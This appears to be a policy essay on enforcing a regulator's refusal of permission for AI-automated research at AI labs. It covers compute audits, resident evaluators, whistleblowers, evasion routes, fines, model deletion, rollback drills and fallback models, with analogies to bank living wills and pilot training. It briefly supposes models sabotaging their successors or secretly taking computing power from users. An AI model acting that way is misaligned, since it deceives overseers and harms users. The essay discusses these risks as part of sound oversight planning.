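A laboratory's own records are the first evidence of compliance. Logs can show which accounts used a model and for what task. Computing records show how much capacity each project received, and the code's history shows who or what wrote each change. IFP suggests that companies publish how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. After a full refusal, the computing used for AI-designed experiments should fall to zero.

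Large training runs are easy to spot in computing accounts. Barnett and colleagues give the top readiness grade to monitoring at data centres and the lowest to monitoring through software, which they say may be easier to subvert. Small projects are much harder to find. Anthropic's alignment agents cost $22 an hour each, so running 100 of them around the clock for 30 days would cost about $1.6 million. That is 0.03% of the $5 billion a month that the hypothetical laboratory spends on computing, so an inspector who looked only at totals would not notice it.

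Labels that mark code as written by agents are easy to remove, so the amount of code is a useful second check. At a laboratory like Anthropic, where the amount of code each engineer produces has risen eightfold, output should fall sharply once the agents stop. If it didn't, inspectors could pick recent changes at random and ask the named authors to show their drafts and explain how they wrote the code. A laboratory could still hide agents' work by merging less of it, but it would then gain less from breaking the rules.

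### Resident evaluators and whistleblowers

People with access to the laboratory can look for work that its records omit. In October 2026, Anthropic began a promising arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators*, that gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

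OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR already had some experience of this kind of work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated publicly that, unless the report said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. It also tried to mark in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) where its judgement depended on evidence the public couldn't see, including five passages missing from Anthropic's published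 report and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. These statements let readers judge how much a redaction matters.

Employee-like access may be enough to notice that agents are still running. But Anthropic has close to 900 employees for each of the six evaluators, and the companies arranged this scrutiny voluntarily, to assess risks rather than to enforce a refusal. A publication delay that is reasonable for an ordinary report could also give a laboratory weeks to continue forbidden work. The authority should therefore require resident evaluators to report any suspected breach to it immediately and in private, and let the company redact only the public version. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to be able to place its own staff in laboratories. Those staff would not depend on the company's goodwill in the same way.

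Employees are probably the best source of information about a secret project. If each person who knows about the project independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 92% with 50 people and 23% with five. Automation weakens this safeguard, because a handful of people can run a project that once needed a large team.

SB 53 protects some employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking or a catastrophic danger created by their company. An employee who reported a breach of a legally binding refusal could probably rely on this protection, but one who reported that managers had ignored their own board's refusal might have to show that the research was catastrophically dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report violations of the law or dangers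 to public safety or security.

### Ways around a refusal

A laboratory that wanted to avoid a refusal without openly defying it could move the research somewhere that the order did not reach.

| Way around the refusal | Countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Call the research product work | Restrict what agents can reach, whatever the project is called | Product improvements that also help training |
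| Use a rival's model | Forbid the activity with any model, and have suppliers block the laboratory's research accounts | Downloaded models and personal accounts |
| Hire a contractor that uses agents | Extend the refusal to research the laboratory pays for, and audit contractors | Buying results after someone else has produced them |
| Move the work to a foreign affiliate | Extend the refusal to every company under the same control | Independent foreign partners |

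Rivals' models may be the easiest way around a refusal, because staff already know how to work with agents. A supplier that runs its model on its own servers can block a customer, but it may see nothing of what the customer does once the customer runs the model privately. Anthropic's contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon prohibited certain uses, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see what the military did. A laboratory can use open-weight models without a supplier's cooperation because anyone can download them, so an authority would have to look for them on the laboratory's own computers.

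A refusal is harder to enforce against contractors that work for several customers. If a laboratory orders an experiment, an auditor can trace the order and the payment. But a laboratory might instead buy a small company that has just found a better training method, and that purchase may be legitimate. The authority could require the laboratory to report such purchases during a refusal, but it could hardly ban them all.

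For foreign affiliates, the authority could borrow from a chip rule that Commerce issued in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. It is meant to prevent companies from countries such as China from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere. A similar test could identify a laboratory's subsidiaries. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, although companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Those reports could help an authority find a laboratory's foreign computers, but it would need another law to control what ran on them.

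### Making a breach unprofitable

A fine discourages a breach only if the laboratory expects to lose more than it gains. If a breach is worth *G* and the authority has a chance *q* of detecting it, the fine *F* has to satisfy:

*q* × *F* > *G*

If secret research were worth $2 billion and the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which the hypothetical laboratory earns in about seven minutes. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would reduce the necessary fine to $4 billion, so better inspection may be more practical than very large fines.

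Penalties for individuals could help. An authority could require a senior executive to certify every month that the forbidden work has stopped. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. Executives who could go to prison would have a strong reason to check what their teams were doing, but they might also try not to learn too much. The certificate should therefore describe both the checks they made and the result.

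### Models built without permission

A laboratory that paid a fine but kept the model it had built could still gain overall. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has dealt with a similar problem by ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company, which it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.

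These orders prevent a company from profiting from data it should not have had. They don't clearly apply to unauthorized research, because a laboratory could break a refusal while using only lawful data. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it would have a better case if the laboratory had falsely told the public that its agents had stopped. Both companies settled, so the cases did not test how far a court would let the FTC go. A law on automated research would do better to provide for deletion itself, and it could require laboratories to accept that remedy as a condition of permission.

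Deciding which models to delete would still be difficult. Everalbum had trained its models on particular photos, but a frontier model might use only lawful data and contain a few improvements that unauthorized agents had found. Deleting a model over one small improvement would be excessive, but sparing every model with a mixed history would make the rule useless. One solution is to presume that any model whose training began after the permission ended came from forbidden work, and let the laboratory prove otherwise from its records. Models that agents had helped to build while the permission was valid would be exempt from deletion.

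The authority would also need to act before the laboratory released the model, because once customers relied on it, deleting it would be disruptive enough that the authority might hesitate, just as it might hesitate to refuse renewal. If investigators suspected sabotage, they would want to study the model, so someone outside the laboratory should keep a sealed copy under strict security.

If forbidden work had put a laboratory six months ahead, its staff could use what they had learned to rebuild the model quickly, even after it was deleted. The authority could instead delay the laboratory's next release by at least six months, which would remove much of the advantage without anyone having to trace every idea back to the forbidden work. The authority would have to estimate how long the lead was, but an approximate delay would deter a laboratory better than a fine it could quickly earn back.

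## Preparation that would keep rollback possible

Penalties can discourage a laboratory from defying a refusal, but they don't help its staff keep training runs, security and customer services working after the agents have gone. A laboratory can prepare for this while it still has its agents, and much of the preparation is cheap, but showing that it would work is harder.

### The parts of a rollback plan

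In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model that proved dangerous after release. They wanted developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a replacement, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also expected withdrawal to become harder as more people depended on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either.

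A laboratory needs similar arrangements for its own research. The table shows illustrative costs for the hypothetical laboratory that earns $6 billion a month and spends $5 billion of it on computing. The figures are based on 12 critical systems and a cost of $1.5 million a year per researcher.

| Part of the plan | Dependence it reduces | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model in regular use | Reliance on the newest model | About 1.3% of output on the hardest tasks |
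| Minimum crew of six for each critical system | Lost skill and missing staff | $11 million a year |
| Documentation written for people | Code that nobody has read | $3 million at first, then $1 million a year |
| Contracts that allow for suspension | Computing bills and promises to customers | $1.2 billion a year |
| Financial reserve for a one-year refusal | Falling revenue | $1 billion a year |

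A fallback model is more likely to stay in working order if people use it. The laboratory could send it one in fifty of its agents' tasks. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded about a third as often in late 2025 as it did six months later, so this would reduce output on such tasks by about 1.3%, and by less on easier ones. Regular use would also reveal tools that no longer work with the older model. After the June order against Anthropic's models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to look for software that automatically adopts the latest model, and to check whether a substitute needs fresh validation before moving work to it.

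The older model may have the same fault as the new one. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that discovers a model has been secretly taking computing power from other users. The developer shuts the model down and does not restore any earlier version until it has checked whether that version could do the same. A laboratory should test its fallback model for known kinds of misbehaviour in advance, and perhaps arrange to use another company's model as well.

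The minimum crew is the group of people who can run a system without any AI. Suppose a system needs at least two of them at any time, and each has a 20% chance of being away or having left. With a crew of three, there is a 10% chance that fewer than two are available. Across 12 such systems, the chance that at least one is short of people is 73%. With crews of six, it falls to about 2%. These figures assume that absences and departures are independent, which would be wrong if a rival hired a whole team. If all 72 people in the crews of six spend a tenth of their time practising, that takes as much time as about seven full-time researchers have.

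The laboratory would also need to keep the crew during a refusal, when rivals with agents might try to recruit them. A bonus of a year's pay for everyone who stayed until the end would cost $108 million, less than the laboratory spends on computing in a day.

Agents can draft the documentation, but people should test it. Someone who does not know the system should try to change it using only the document, and the team should rewrite whatever misled that person. The document should explain why the team made its main choices, what normal output looks like and which other programs use that output. One sentence explaining why the scoring program filled in missing scores with a median might save an engineer days. If two people spent four weeks on each system, the work would take about two years of staff time in total. Keeping each document accurate might then take one person a day a month.

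The computing contracts and the reserve cost far more. If suppliers charged 10% extra for the right to cancel $1 billion a month of computing, the laboratory would pay an additional $1.2 billion a year. A one-year refusal in which revenue fell by 5% a month would use up about $20 billion. Borrowing that amount at 9% and holding it in reserve at 4% would cost $1 billion a year. Contracts with customers are cheaper to adapt. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies include exceptions in their guarantees of uninterrupted service, so that they are not under pressure to restore a dangerous model, and set clear refund terms in advance.

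On these assumptions, the measures that preserve skill and knowledge cost much less than a thousandth of the laboratory's budget. A laboratory could plausibly say that it can't afford a large enough reserve, but cost would be a much weaker excuse for having nobody who can run its training software.

### An illustrative rollback drill

A rollback plan that looks complete could still fail on the first day. A rollback drill tests the plan by having teams work for a set period as they would if permission were refused. The drill described here is invented, and a laboratory would need to adjust its initial pass marks after a trial.

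The drill involves 60 people from three teams whose work is connected. Twenty-five run the software for large training runs, 20 maintain the scoring program and its data, and 15 test models for dangerous behaviour. For five working days, they work without agents, chat assistants or automated code review. Models that only grade answers stay on, because training would stop without them. People outside the drill continue using the fallback model to monitor security.

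The authority chooses the week and gives two days' notice. On the first morning, the examiners remove two people from each team for the week, one chosen at random and the other the person colleagues consult most often. The teams then keep a medium-sized training run going, do ordinary tasks the examiners have picked from their queues, and repair faults the examiners have planted in a copy of their systems. A mistake in the copy can't damage the laboratory's main training run.

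| Measure | How the examiners measure it | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | Completed tasks, weighted by size, compared with a normal week with agents | At least 20% in the first drill |
| Time to repair a fault | Twelve planted faults: four cause crashes and eight produce plausible wrong numbers | At least ten repaired within the week, half of those within a day |
| Errors | Outside reviewers check all finished tasks and repairs after the drill | Serious errors in at most one in ten, and none that would ruin a training run |

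If agents had quadrupled output, 25% of it would remain without them, or perhaps 15% after lost skill and time spent on unfamiliar code. The 20% mark falls between the two. Later drills should be judged by the number of tasks completed compared with the first drill, because if agents became twice as productive, unaided work would fall from 20% of normal output to 10% even if people had lost no skill.

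Most of the planted faults are silent, because staff who have stopped reading code would probably struggle most with silent ones. A one-day limit on every repair would be too strict, since the fault Claude traced in two hours at Anthropic would normally have taken a person two or three days.

Twelve faults are usually enough to distinguish a capable team from a weak one. A team with a 90% chance of repairing each fault has an 89% chance of repairing at least ten, while a team with a 60% chance of repairing each has only an 8% chance of repairing that many. Allowing a second attempt reduces the capable team's chance of failing to about 1%, but raises the weak team's chance of passing to 16%.

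Suppose the teams finish 22% of their normal work with few errors but repair only nine of the twelve faults, and the three they miss are all in a data-filtering program that agents rewrote last quarter. The teams fail, so agents may not change that program again until two people can explain it, and the teams must repeat the fault test with new faults within 60 days. All other work continues as before. The result is useful even if no authority ever refuses permission, because the laboratory has found a program that could corrupt its training data without anyone noticing.

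This drill uses 300 days of staff time. Four examiners working for three weeks would add 60 days, bringing the total cost to about $2.3 million. The net cost is lower because some of the staff time produces ordinary work.

If every team spent one week a year on a drill, drills would take about 2% of the laboratory's working time. If teams produced 20% of their normal output during that week, the laboratory would lose about 1.7% of a year's work. Research would fall four to six days behind, depending on how much its pace also relies on computing power. That delay would matter in a close race, but it is much shorter than the weeks for which OpenAI held back its largest training run in August.

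One week is too short to show whether people could keep working without the agents. They can postpone difficult experiments until the agents return, and nobody is likely to resign over a bad week. The 72 people in the minimum crews should also do a four-week drill every two years, in which they have to design and carry out a new experiment. This would take an average of about three person-years annually, or $4.5 million.

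A laboratory that considered only its own interests might still decide against drills. If there were a 5% chance each year that the authority would refuse permission, and drills would shorten the resulting delay by three months, the expected saving would be about four and a half days a year, roughly the time the drills take. The public gains more, because an authority can refuse permission more readily if it knows that the laboratory would cope. This is a good reason for the authority to require drills instead of leaving the decision to the laboratory.

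### Terms that would limit dependence

An authorization could include the drill and other limits as conditions, and should start to do so well before a laboratory has handed over most of its research. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, define a threshold that measures dependence directly. A laboratory crosses it when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, staff should thoroughly understand the details that matter for safety, and the laboratory should have a plan to restrict suspicious agents or shut them down. They warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

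OpenAI may already be close to this threshold. In a survey of its staff, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for temporary access to frontier agents. The survey question was slightly different, but the answer suggests that a laboratory that has not started preparing is late.

Short terms give the authority more chances to act before dependence grows. Under a six-month authorization, a laboratory could hold its drill in the third month and repeat any failed part in the fifth, so the authority would have the results before deciding whether to renew. Monthly renewals, however, would take a lot of staff time and would probably become a formality.

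A limit on unreviewed work would control how much people have to learn after a refusal. If staff can read and understand *r* lines of code a month, and the authority wants them to be able to catch up within *T* months, the largest acceptable backlog is:

limit = *r* × *T*

Suppose the team responsible for a system can learn 25,000 lines of code a month and should be able to catch up in two months. The limit on the backlog of code they haven't learned is then 50,000 lines. If agents add 40,000 lines a month, the backlog grows by 15,000 a month and reaches the limit after a little over three months. The agents then have to slow down to the 25,000 lines a month that the team can learn. Comprehension audits could check whether people had understood the code or only scrolled through it.

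Renewal should depend on passing a drill, but a pass should not be sufficient, because the drill tests whether the laboratory could manage without its agents, not whether their research is safe. After a failure, the authority could grant a shorter term or stop agents from changing the systems that failed, and refuse renewal only if the laboratory did not improve. The authority is more likely to impose a moderate penalty than to shut down all automated research over a failed drill.

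The authorization could also set out a staged withdrawal. For example, only the fallback model might write code during the first month after a refusal. For the next two months, the model might explain code to staff but not change it, and after that people would work alone. The laboratory would have a strong incentive to run as many agents as possible before the first deadline, so the authority should cap the agents' computing at the average of the previous three months. If the authority suspected sabotage, it would skip the stages.

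*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, argues more generally for gradual measures. Chips and algorithms continue to improve while companies are barred from training larger models, so progress can be unusually fast once a short pause ends. The post recommends a cap on the computing that companies use for research, with a rising tax below the cap, and would adjust both as evidence arrived. This would suit an authority worried about the speed of research, but it would do little about a model that might be sabotaging its successors, because fewer agents could still do that.

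The terms should apply to every laboratory. Otherwise, a laboratory that trained crews and documented its code would be at a disadvantage to rivals that did neither. One of IFP's criteria for policy is that more cautious companies should not be systematically disadvantaged. This is difficult to achieve because preparation makes a refusal less disruptive. An authority that weighed only the harms and benefits of refusing would find it easiest to refuse the best-prepared laboratory, and every laboratory would learn to prepare badly. To prevent this, the authority should give unprepared laboratories shorter and narrower permissions from the start.

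*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests how laboratories could share the burden of stopping. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some research and notify other developers, which would pause related work. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. The scheme could be voluntary, set out in a formal agreement or required by law. An agreement among competitors to hold back research might break competition law, which is another reason to prefer a government rule.

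### A delay before new models do research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published several proposals in mid-2026 for slowing the leading American laboratories. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* would let the laboratories use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model would normally reach the public before it began to work on its successors, and the delay would leave more time to discover whether it was trustworthy.

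Under this rule, laboratories would normally work with a fallback model. If the authority found a problem with a new model, it would not need to remove that model from research, because laboratories would not be using it yet. However, they could still become completely dependent on models that were nine months old, so the rule would not keep anyone practised at working without AI.

Another option would make laboratories use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. In the hypothetical laboratory, this would leave 5%, or $250 million a month, for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. It would then have less reason to pass off capability research as safety work, because its competitors would benefit. Requiring publication protects a safety exemption better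 than asking an inspector to judge each project's purpose, although researchers might avoid experiments that would reveal valuable methods.

The large share of computing reserved for customers would also reduce financial dependence, because the laboratory would already be earning money from most of its computers when a refusal came. But both limits apply only to computing, so a laboratory could meet them and still lose the last person who understood its training software.

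AI Futures Project thinks the government could slow development today with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. That is plausible for its simplest option, a temporary pause on improving models, because laboratories could keep using their agents for other work. Taking the agents away would demand more from the staff. The group also recommends trying out its proposals early. It is confident that aggressive slowing would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. That would be a bad time to begin preparing for a rollback, because a company in that position has little commercial reason to keep the engineers a rollback would require.

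### Banks that plan for their own failure

Large banks have had to make comparable plans since the financial crisis of 2008. In the United States, a bank's resolution plan, or living will, explains how it could go through bankruptcy without causing wider damage. In April 2016, regulators found that the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. They gave the five banks until October 1 to correct the plans (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). A bank that failed to do so could face stricter financial requirements or limits on its growth, and after two more years regulators could make it sell parts of its business.

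Regulators used these powers in December 2016, when they decided that Wells Fargo had not corrected its plan and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. The bank satisfied them the following spring. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), the latest review found no deficiencies or shortcomings at any of the eight banks.

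Deadlines and moderate penalties clearly improved the plans, but none of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether the plans would work. Jonathan Gould, a board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is dissatisfied with the process and abstained from the vote to release the latest feedback, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

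Switzerland came closest to using such a plan. Credit Suisse was losing deposits rapidly in March 2023, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had spent months preparing to rescue it by converting its debts into shares. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports that FINMA had valued the bank twice, discussed the legal documents with foreign regulators, and cut the time it needed to act to five days, from between seven and ten. The plan was ready on Sunday, March 19, and would have reopened the bank the next morning with a very large cushion of capital.

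Instead of using the plan, the authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse, with the help of emergency laws and government guarantees. Fortune (2023) quotes the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, who said that winding up such a bank under the plan was legally possible but that the economic damage would be "considerable". A factsheet from the Federal Department of Finance (2023) gives three reasons for the decision: the plan might have started an international crisis, clients had lost too much confidence, and the takeover was less risky.

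The Credit Suisse case suggests that a good rollback plan may not be enough to make an authority willing to refuse permission. The regulator had the legal power, a finished plan and the support of its foreign counterparts, and the government still chose an easier option. For an authority overseeing a laboratory, the easier option might be to renew permission for another six months with a few extra conditions.

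The preparation still helped. FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have carried out the plan if the banks had not reached an agreement that day, so the authorities could negotiate knowing they had another way to stop the collapse. The review concluded that the plan had been workable, and urged regulators to test and simulate more of how they would make and carry out decisions. An authority responsible for AI research should likewise take part in the drills itself. Officials who have practised refusing permission and dealing with the complaints that follow may find a real refusal less alarming.

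Regulators were less prepared when three American regional banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in the same year. They had little planning information on the banks and very little time to make new plans. The Financial Stability Board considers it critically important that a failing bank can quickly produce the information a buyer needs and carry out a plan to keep essential staff. A laboratory would need the same abilities on the day it lost its agents.

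A plan can also meet the legal requirements and still be unusable. FINMA's *UBS resolution report* (2025) found that the bank's emergency plan largely complied with the rules but could not be "regarded as executable". FINMA became stricter after Credit Suisse's collapse and rejected the emergency plan of another bank, PostFinance, because it was not ready to implement. trend.at's *Aufsicht* (2026) reports that FINMA approved UBS's 2025 recovery plan, which covers the bank's own efforts to save itself. It was the first such approval since UBS took over Credit Suisse. finews.ch's *Finma hält UBS im Krisenfall für sanierungsfähig* (2026) adds that a rescue would still depend on state-backed emergency funding.

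FINMA's *Assessment process for UBS's resolvability* explains that the regulator repeats its assessment every year and can make the bank hold more capital or cash if the bank does not remove obstacles to its resolution in time. A similar rule would work well for laboratories, which could be required to hold a larger reserve until they passed a drill. That money would be available if the authority refused permission to a laboratory that was still unprepared.

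### Leaving a supplier and flying by hand

European financial firms also have to plan for losing technology suppliers that support critical functions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have exit plans, test them, review them periodically and identify alternatives. Their contracts must provide for a transition period during which the supplier continues its service.

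Laboratories could use similar terms with computing suppliers and with any company that provides a fallback model. But there seems to be no public example of a large bank using such a plan to leave a major cloud provider in an emergency, so the evidence so far is mostly that firms can write these plans. The rules are also written for firms that can move to another supplier or do the work themselves, while a laboratory under a full rollback has only its own staff.

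Airlines offer better evidence about keeping people in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found that errors in hand flying had increased. It now requires airline pilots to practise tasks such as flying by hand with unreliable speed readings. The pilots of Air France flight 447 faced that problem in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. They lost control of the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

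In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This suggests that a laboratory can't rely on senior researchers' long careers to keep them ready to work without automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of the result. The study also did not show that practice prevents accidents.

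In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the Federal Aviation Administration was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. An authority that only encouraged researchers to practise working without AI would have the same difficulty checking whether they did. Requiring drills with recorded results would at least give it some evidence.

Pilots practise in short sessions throughout their careers, and laboratories could do the same. An hour of unaided work each week takes about as much time as one full week a year, and would probably preserve skill better. But the weekly hour can't test whether a team could run a whole system alone, so a laboratory would need the full week too. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that flying requires, so researchers should spend the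 hour diagnosing strange results instead of typing routine code.

### Staged drills and ageing fallback models

A laboratory has good reasons to make a drill look more successful than it is. It could finish difficult work the week before, put its best people on the participating teams, or let them copy code that agents had prepared. Examiners can prevent some of this by choosing the week, the tasks and the people to remove. They can also check the participants' accounts for requests to models, although personal phones would be harder to monitor.

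Output after the drill can also show whether a team postponed work. If a team that normally finishes 100 tasks a week completes 20 during the drill and 150 in the week after it, it probably postponed about 50 until the agents came back. That may be sensible management rather than cheating, but the team could not do it during a year-long refusal. The examiners should therefore set some tasks that have to be finished before the drill ends.

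A laboratory might also fail on purpose to convince the authority that a refusal would be ruinous. Under the terms suggested here, it would then lose part of its permission and have to hold a larger reserve. Its staff would also have to pretend to examiners who knew the field that they could not repair their own systems.

Keeping a fallback model useful gets harder as the code grows beyond what the model can handle. The laboratory can measure this each month by planting faults in recent code and recording how many the fallback model repairs. Suppose it repairs 85% at first and loses five percentage points a month. If the laboratory needs at least 70%, the model will be too weak after the third month.

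The authority could approve a newer fallback, but each replacement would be closer to the newest model and might share whatever problem leads the authority to refuse permission. If the authority updates the fallback every three months, it may have only three more months of experience with the fallback than with the model it distrusts.

A laboratory could instead limit its code to what the fallback model can handle. Before agents merged a change to a critical system, the fallback would have to explain the change correctly and repair a fault planted in it. If the fallback failed, the agents would have to simplify the change. This would slow the newest agents down and might rule out some of their best ideas, so it would make sense only for the dozen or so systems the laboratory can't do without. Code that an older model can follow is probably easier for people to follow too, but the laboratory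 would have to test that.
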